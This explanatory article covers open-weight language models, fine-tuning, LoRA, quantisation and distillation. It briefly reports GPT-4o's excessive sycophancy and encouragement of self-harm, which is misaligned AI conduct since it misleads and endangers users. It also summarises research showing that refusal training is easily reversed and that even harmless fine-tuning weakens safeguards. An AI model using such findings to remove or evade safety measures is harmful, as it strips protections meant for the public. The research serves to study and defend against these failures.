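# Open-weight models and distillation: customisation, copying and control

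## What are open-weight models, fine-tuning and distillation?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls. Both terms apply mostly to large language models, which take in text, and often images, and write prose or code in reply. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Moonshot AI's Kimi models and DeepSeek's models, both from Chinese companies, are open-weight.

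Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, or use it to train another model, which is called distillation. Once others have the weights, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or recall the copies. Distillation can also work without the weights, because a model's answers are enough to pass on part of its ability, so outsiders can partly copy closed models too.

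### Weights, training and refusals

A language model turns input into output through a very long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that chain, and there are billions of them, or trillions in the largest models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that the weights determine how a model prioritises the parts of its input, and so hold what it has learned. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to improve the output slightly by some measure. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, a fairly short program and enough computer chips can run the model.

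In pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it, while training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of science this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Dangerous knowledge from pretraining will therefore usually remain when a developer releases the weights.

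A newly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in later training, first with example conversations and then by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. During this training, many models also learn to write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text they produce while working towards an answer.

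Refusal training is part of this later training. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline, such as requests for help building a weapon, paired with refusals, until it also declines similar requests it has not seen before. This is one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Other safeguards are outside the weights, such as a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks some of them. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Refusal training is also often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

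Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data. A law firm might train a general model on a few thousand of its own contracts and its lawyers' comments on them, so that the model drafts comments in the firm's style. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and it costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining did because the model has already learned the language and most of the subject. It can also weaken refusals, and Casper and colleagues cite findings that this happens even when the user didn't intend it. Tampering means deliberately changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards weaken or its harmful abilities grow.

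Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest case, a developer puts a large number of questions to the teacher, stores the answers, and trains the student until it answers in much the same way. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. It may be an existing model, in which case the training is both distillation and fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, whatever the source of the training data. A developer with the teacher's weights can also use other information, such as the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative word. With a closed model, the developer usually gets only the answers. Companies that sell access to closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and they call distillation against their terms "illicit", "adversarial"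 or an "attack". The neutral term is unauthorised distillation. A derivative model is any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation.

### From API-only access to full release

Developers can choose how open to make a model. With a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model at the end of 2026, customers send requests through an API (an interface between programs) and get answers back. They can write instructions for the model but cannot access its weights.

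Hosted fine-tuning gives customers somewhat more control. The customer uploads training data, the provider trains a private variant on it, and the customer uses that variant through the same API without receiving the weights. OpenAI offered this for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The provider can inspect the data and refuse the job, but this protection is incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that several studies demonstrated tampering through such services.

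A developer can then publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. People often call such a model "open source", though that overstates how open it is. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for releases that also include the training data and code, because outsiders can't replicate the model without them. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. None included the description of its training data that the definition requires. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it.

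Some developers release their training data and code as well as the weights. The American research institute Ai2 did so with Olmo 3, a reasoning model published in November 2025, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything. Data and code matter a great deal to scientists, who can use them to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. They matter less for control, because a developer loses most of its control over a model once the weights are public, whatever else it publishes. Licences can attach conditions to the download, but they do not stop a copy from running.

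### What a developer can still do after release

A closed developer keeps its powers because every request passes through computers that it or a contracted host operates. An open-weight developer has the same powers over any service it runs itself, but none over copies on other people's machines.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model, once downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can log requests and search them for misuse | The developer sees nothing of private use |
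| Filter requests and answers | The developer runs the filters, and users cannot remove them | The developer can supply filters, and whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Ban users | The developer can check identities and close accounts | The developer cannot shut out anyone who has a copy |
| Patch | The developer replaces the model for its users | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were |
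| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off | The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies go on working |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. Outside evaluation after the release found that it was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version for users of the service. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by the time Casper and colleagues wrote had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If a comparable fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already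 downloaded. Casper and colleagues report no such fault in gpt-oss, and a download count is only a loose guide to how many copies are in use.

The table somewhat overstates the contrast between open and closed models. Large open-weight models require expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can log and filter use and ban users much as a closed developer can. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer stops serving it. But a determined user can change hosts or rent machines, and no one can reliably stop existing copies from circulating. A closed developer's powers help only if it uses them, and users can still sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards with cleverly written prompts.

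Many users want the permanence of open weights, although it also makes a faulty release hard to undo. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include running a model privately, with no data going back to the provider, and having a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. A hospital that has tested one version of a model, for example, can keep using that version.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

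How much this loss of control matters depends partly on how good the open models are. At the end of 2026, the best of them were about three months behind the best public closed models on a broad measure of ability, and perhaps six or seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the leading developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). American companies that publish weights include Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Llama and, more recently, Muse), Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss), and the French company Mistral does too. The strongest closed models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some companies, including OpenAI and Google, offer both open and closed models, and Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models behind an API. In August 2026, by Mozilla's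 count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. People choose open-weight models partly because of their price. One long test run that cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

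The three-month figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Estimates made on launch day therefore give a smaller lag than an average over the months between launches.

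In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

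Three months later Lee and Barry, of the AI research group Epoch AI, put the lag near the top of that range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. That put it above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and a little below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The two April models had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. In July, AISI had cautioned that the narrower gap it found did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps. By October they had nearly done so, on Epoch AI's scores. Neither estimate covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November.

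Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they use different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January. It counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open model to score higher, the same data would have given a lag of six months.

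The choice of task matters at least as much. Mozilla found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat its closed rivals at building web pages, nearly matched them at command-line work (88.3 points to 88.8), and was clearly behind in expert professional work. Mozilla notes that the companies themselves ran most of these tests. Open models were about seven months behind closed ones in a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-assembled furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

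Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Once test questions are public, a developer can tune a model to them, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than other developers do. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall and thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its practical performance. Raschka's method puts the same model 95 days behind at launch.

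All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model was released to the public or, for Mythos Preview, the date its developer let outsiders test it. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that laboratories often have stronger models in private, so the time between a laboratory first having an ability and anyone being able to download it is probably longer than the published lags. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The extra months before release help defenders only if the laboratory gives them early access.

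## How do users customise an open-weight model?

An open-weight model that is some months behind the best closed ones can still be the better choice for a narrow job, because its users can train it on examples of that job. Suppose a hospital wants software to draft notes from consultation transcripts. It has thousands of transcripts and the notes its doctors wrote from them, and would rather not send either to an outside company. Its staff would choose a model, prepare the examples, train the model on them, test the result and install it.

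### From starting model to working system

The starting model has to handle the language the doctors speak, run on machines the hospital can afford and come with a suitable licence. Lambert notes that Qwen and gpt-oss carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model, while Llama 4's licence requires derivative models to have "Llama" in their names. Many developers publish two versions of a model, one from before it is trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and one from after. A small team usually starts from the later version because it would otherwise have to do that training itself.

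Each training example pairs a transcript with a note that a doctor has approved. Staff remove duplicates and errors, and set some examples aside for testing. They also remove patients' names as far as they can, because a model can memorise its training text and repeat it later. Baseten (2025), a company that trains and hosts models for customers, ran experiments on a task of this kind with up to 30,000 examples, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

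Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. It works like pretraining, but on the chosen examples. Given a transcript x, the model assigns a probability to each token y of the approved note, taking into account the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model rates every token of the approved note as likely. A correct token with a probability of 0.25 adds about 1.39 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

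Some projects use preference training or reinforcement training, though many need neither. Approved notes don't show which of two passable drafts is better, so doctors can compare pairs of drafts. Preference training then makes the preferred draft more likely and the rejected one less likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Reinforcement training suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that runs or filling in every required field of a form. The model makes several attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

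Finally, staff run the original and the tuned model on the examples they set aside. If the tuned model does better and passes the safety tests described below, they install it and keep the original weights so they can switch back.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and it takes much more memory than running the model. For each weight in training, common methods store three further numbers: the latest calculated effect on the loss and two running averages of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the model's own weights and trained a small addition to them:

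W′ = W + BA.

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a table of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another, and W′ is the version the tuned model uses. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, while B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, but A and B together contain only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only these numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the extra memory needed for training shrinks in proportion, because the training program keeps running averages only for A and B.

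The rank limits what the addition can do. A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction of 4,096 numbers, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the input. That is often enough, because most customisation draws on abilities the model already has. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original when tuning begins.

Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. Memory fell much less because the frozen weights still have to be loaded. After training, users can add BA to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep A and B in a separate small file, called an adapter, and swap adapters on one copy of the model.

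How well LoRA compares with full fine-tuning depends mainly on the amount of data. In Baseten's clinical experiments, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at that size. According to Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, the American company Thinking Machines Lab found that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Kellogg (2025) writes in *ThinkyMachines* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the dataset is small and the job isn't pretraining. LoRA also does well in reinforcement training, where each attempt yields little information, often a single score.

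Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can score equally on the new task but differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, and that LoRA makes the model forget less of what it learned before. The forgetting under LoRA came mostly from a few strong new directions that it had introduced into the matrices. Scaling these down after training recovered much of what was lost, with little drop in performance on the new task.

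### Quantisation, merging and hardware

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 different values, with a separate scaling factor for each small block of weights. The same model then takes up a little over 15 gigabytes. The rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and reduces it more at lower precision.

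Merging combines several tuned models without further training. If two teams have fine-tuned the same starting model, one for medical notes and the other for Portuguese, someone can average their weights or add both adapters to the original. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for mixing adapters so that one model can handle several tasks. Merging takes little compute, but the two sets of changes can interfere with each other, so the merged model may not perform well even if both tuned models do.

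A good laptop can run many open-weight models. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, ran versions of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model and the 106-billion-weight GLM-4.5 Air on his laptop. At 16 bits per weight, GLM-4.5 Air would have needed about 212 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, so he must have used a compressed version.

The largest models are too large for almost any individual user to customise. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. Even at 4 bits, those weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill seven data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for working memory. LoRA does not remove this obstacle, because the frozen model still has to fit in memory. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier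 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. The right to modify the weights of such models is therefore worth most to companies and well-funded laboratories.

### Where local control matters

Tse and colleagues say that users particularly benefit from having the weights when sensitive data must stay on the premises, when the internet connection is unreliable, or when the users speak a language that commercial developers neglect. These reasons are plausible, but their account of the benefits includes no results from particular deployments.

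Experiments by Baseten, which sells training and hosting, suggest that a clinic could adapt a model to note-writing with a small adapter and have it perform as well as one that was fully fine-tuned. This makes it more realistic for the clinic to train on confidential medical data using its own hardware. The experiments compare training methods and do not show whether doctors saved time or made fewer mistakes.

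Willison (2025), in *TIL*, demonstrated offline use by running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition mathematics problems. The run took about three and a half hours on a MacBook Pro and sent no requests to OpenAI. That is slow for a test suite but usable for one person's questions. The case for neglected languages rests more on the mechanism than on a demonstration. Speakers who have the weights and enough text can train a model themselves without waiting for a company to find their market worthwhile.

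### Derivatives and downloads

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025. Many of these models are derivatives of a few families. In August 2026 the company counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, in a report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of the year. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and versions ready for fine-tuning.

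Alibaba counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba may be including copies on other platforms. The same article reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Both kinds of count exaggerate how much customisation goes on. A derivative may be only a compressed copy or an abandoned experiment, which is why Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only those with more than five downloads. Qwen led by that measure too. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads between January and August 2026. Models with under a billion weights, far smaller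 than those that compete with Claude or GPT, account for 83% of all downloads to date.

Reliance on a few model families also spreads their faults. Tse and colleagues point out that if a popular starting model has a bias or a security weakness, its derivatives may inherit it.

### What customisation can break

Training on the hospital's transcripts could make the model more likely to help with weapons or fraud, even though the transcripts contain nothing about either. Qi and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to harmful requests. With one collection, the share of seriously harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and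 from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A second collection had a similar but smaller effect.

Later work confirms that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight open-weight models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, the paper's threshold for weakened refusal.

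Whether fine-tuning weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests depended largely on the type of data. In the main experiment, which used LoRA on seven of the models, general instruction-following data weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs. Mathematics problems and medical examination questions weakened it in only 3 of 42 runs, all with the same model and the mathematics problems. Cao and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on two models, with general data only. This weakened refusal more than LoRA did, and the tuned models complied with between 41% and 84% of harmful requests.

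Training a model on narrow professional data may make it less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 33% to 38% of the requests in three safety tests. Cao and colleagues had trained the same model on medical questions and found almost no change. The safety tests overlapped only in part, and the training settings probably differed, so a hospital could not safely assume either result for its own model.

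Chance also affects a customised model's compliance with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues repeated each training job three times, changing only the random starting conditions, and compliance differed by up to 26 points between repeats, with a median difference of 5 points. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well these figures apply to models with trillions.

Tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably even though the model still distinguishes them from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues tested for this distinction with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in all 138 models,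 including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the start of the answer, however, the internal activity for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models whose refusals had weakened more. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information is present in a model, not what the model uses.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect more directly by copying internal activity between the original and tuned versions of a model. Whether the model refused or complied depended mostly on its last layers. In their experiments, tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to raise the rate of unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a customer who checked only those questions would have noticed little wrong.

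Repair should be fairly easy if the model still distinguishes harmful requests, and some results support this. Guo and colleagues found that a few examples of refusals could restore the behaviour. LoRA also gave some protection, but less as the training data grew. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed refusals into the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best mixture reduced the rate of seriously harmful replies from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and doubling the number of refusals did not reduce it further.

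Other remedies work on the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its safety training and adjusts a LoRA update that departs too far from the difference between them. This requires both sets of weights, which users of many open-weight models have. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring refusal behaviour from the original model to the tuned one after fine-tuning has damaged it. RefusalGuard's method works during training instead, and it kept harmful answers low with slightly lower accuracy on the task. All these methods are for users who want to keep the safeguards, and anyone who wants to remove them can choose not to use the methods.

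Fine-tuning can also improve refusals when that is its aim. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way and to point people to outside help. Its overall refusal quality rose by 28%, and it did better on a separate test of harmful requests, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by about four points.

### What to test again

Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, give the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that the training also removed safety measures. They recommend that providers warn customers of this. A warning is of use only if the customer then tests the tuned model, and the research suggests testing the following:

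- The job itself and general ability, together with safety. A damaged model can seem safe because it answers everything badly. Qi and colleagues suspected this when longer training did not make their models more harmful.
- Harmful requests of many kinds, with the same questions and the same grader before and after. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that conclusions varied substantially with the test and with the model used as judge. It also found much weaker protection against abuse aimed at disabled people than against racial or religious abuse, which an average score would hide.
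- Harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Extra safety training can block more than 95% of unsafe prompts on some tests but also cause false refusals, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). In a hospital, a model that won't discuss overdoses is a serious nuisance.
- The tone and content of ordinary answers. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found threats and sexual insults in the output of a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that the original model had not produced. It still refused most harmful requests, so a count of refusals would have missed them.

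Staff should run the tests on the exact version that will be used, after any merging or quantisation, and repeat them after every new training run. Cao and colleagues found differences between repeats of the same job, so a pass last month is weak evidence about today's model, even if both models were trained with the same data and settings.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Customers who fine-tune closed models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, run into the same problem. But their provider can help, because the tuned model stays on its computers. It can reject suspicious training data, add examples of refusals, test the tuned model before the customer gets access and keep filtering its answers afterwards.

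Inspecting the data is the weakest of these measures. A filter can catch openly harmful examples, but the harmless collections in Qi and colleagues' experiments contained none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring individual examples by how much they degrade safety, which might let a provider remove the worst. However, Guo and colleagues found that random examples weakened refusal about as much as those that conflicted most or least with the model's safety training, which counts against relying on such scores. Testing the finished variant is more promising, because it measures the damage whatever caused it.

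Henderson and colleagues point out that inspection also reduces the customer's privacy, which could be reason enough for the hospital to avoid a hosted service. They concluded in January 2024 that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carried risks close to those of an open one. That overstates the risk when the provider tests variants and filters their answers, but it is fair when the provider only scans the training data.

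OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's published timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company also shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Henderson and colleagues listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the other companies that offered or planned such services, but that list is nearly three years old.

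Customers can also pay a hosted service to train an open-weight model for them. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, for LoRA training in October 2025. The customer's data still goes to an outside company, but the base model remains available whatever that company does. By contrast, models fine-tuned through OpenAI stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new training jobs.

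## How does distillation pass abilities from one model to another?

In distillation, one model, the teacher, supplies the training examples for another, the student. By contrast, when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its doctors' notes, people write the examples. The teacher can also provide a probability for every word it might have written instead, which a doctor's note doesn't contain. Depending on the developer's access to the teacher, the student may learn from these probabilities, the teacher's finished answers, or the teacher's scores for the student's own work.

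Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted models that needed less computation to run. Averaging the predictions of many neural networks usually gives better results than using one, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. They therefore trained one small network to reproduce the predictions of a large network, or of a group of networks, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

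### Soft targets and temperature

The networks in these experiments sorted images and sounds into fixed classes. Such a network computes a score for every class, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here zᵢ is the score for class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher model with three classes gives a photograph of a car scores of 4, 2 and 0.

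| Class | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

An ordinary label gives only the right class, which amounts to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. The teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, also distinguish between the wrong classes. At temperature 1, the teacher gives a truck about seven times the probability of a carrot. In a similar example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. These differences reflect what the teacher has learned about which things look alike.

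Training brings the student's probabilities, Q, closer to the teacher's, P. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Many programs instead minimise cross-entropy, which exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the student learns the same thing either way.

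Suppose a student also gives "car" a probability of 0.867 but divides the rest equally, with 0.067 each for "truck" and "carrot". Training on the ordinary label would lower the scores for both wrong answers by the same amount. Training on soft targets at temperature 1 changes each score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities. It raises the score for "truck", because 0.067 is below the teacher's 0.117, lowers the score for "carrot", because 0.067 is above the teacher's 0.016, and leaves the score for "car" unchanged. The student therefore learns from one photograph of a car that cars look more like trucks than like carrots.

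A confident teacher makes this harder, because its probabilities for wrong answers are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 the probabilities are reversed. Raising the temperature of both models during training gives such differences more weight. In the car example, the KL divergence is 0.044 at temperature 1 and 0.038 at temperature 2. But higher temperatures also shrink the adjustments made in training, so developers commonly multiply the loss by T² to compensate. This raises the loss at temperature 2 to 0.153, about three and a half times the loss at temperature 1. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

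Hinton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from a single weight that made the student answer "3" too rarely. After they corrected that weight, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The 98.6% is slightly inflated, because they chose the size of the correction to give the best score on the test itself.

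A language model solves a similar classification problem at every step, with tens of thousands of possible tokens as the classes. A thousand-token answer therefore gives the student a thousand sets of soft targets. Temperature seems to matter less for language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1.

### Training on the teacher's written answers

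The simplest way to distil a language model is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's stored answers, without using the teacher's probabilities. Researchers often call this off-policy distillation, because the student trains on text it did not write.

Written answers carry less information than soft targets. If a teacher's probabilities for the next word are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, its answer contains only one of the three words. A developer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question a thousand times, but that works only near the start of an answer. After a few dozen words, the wording of almost every answer is unique, so the developer has only one sample of the word that follows.

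Training a student model on a teacher's written answers works with any teacher that produces text, and the developer can check the answers before using them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba did this for its flagship Qwen3 models, which began their reasoning training with solutions written by an earlier model, QwQ-32B. Alibaba removed solutions that had wrong final answers, were repetitive, showed signs of guessing or mixed languages. It kept this stage small, to teach the basic pattern of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

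"Distillation" now often refers to this kind of data production, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Companies also distil their own models. She noted that Google distils larger Gemini models to make its Gemini Flash models.

### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from the teacher's text may do badly once it writes its own. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early slip puts the student in a position that never came up in its training, where it is more likely to slip again. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, dealt with this by training the student on its own attempts. One round of training goes as follows:

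1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher processes that answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The improved student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's probabilities show where, and which next steps would have been better. Reinforcement training might give only one score for the whole attempt. But the student has to write passable answers from the start, or the teacher has little worth correcting. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with students that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

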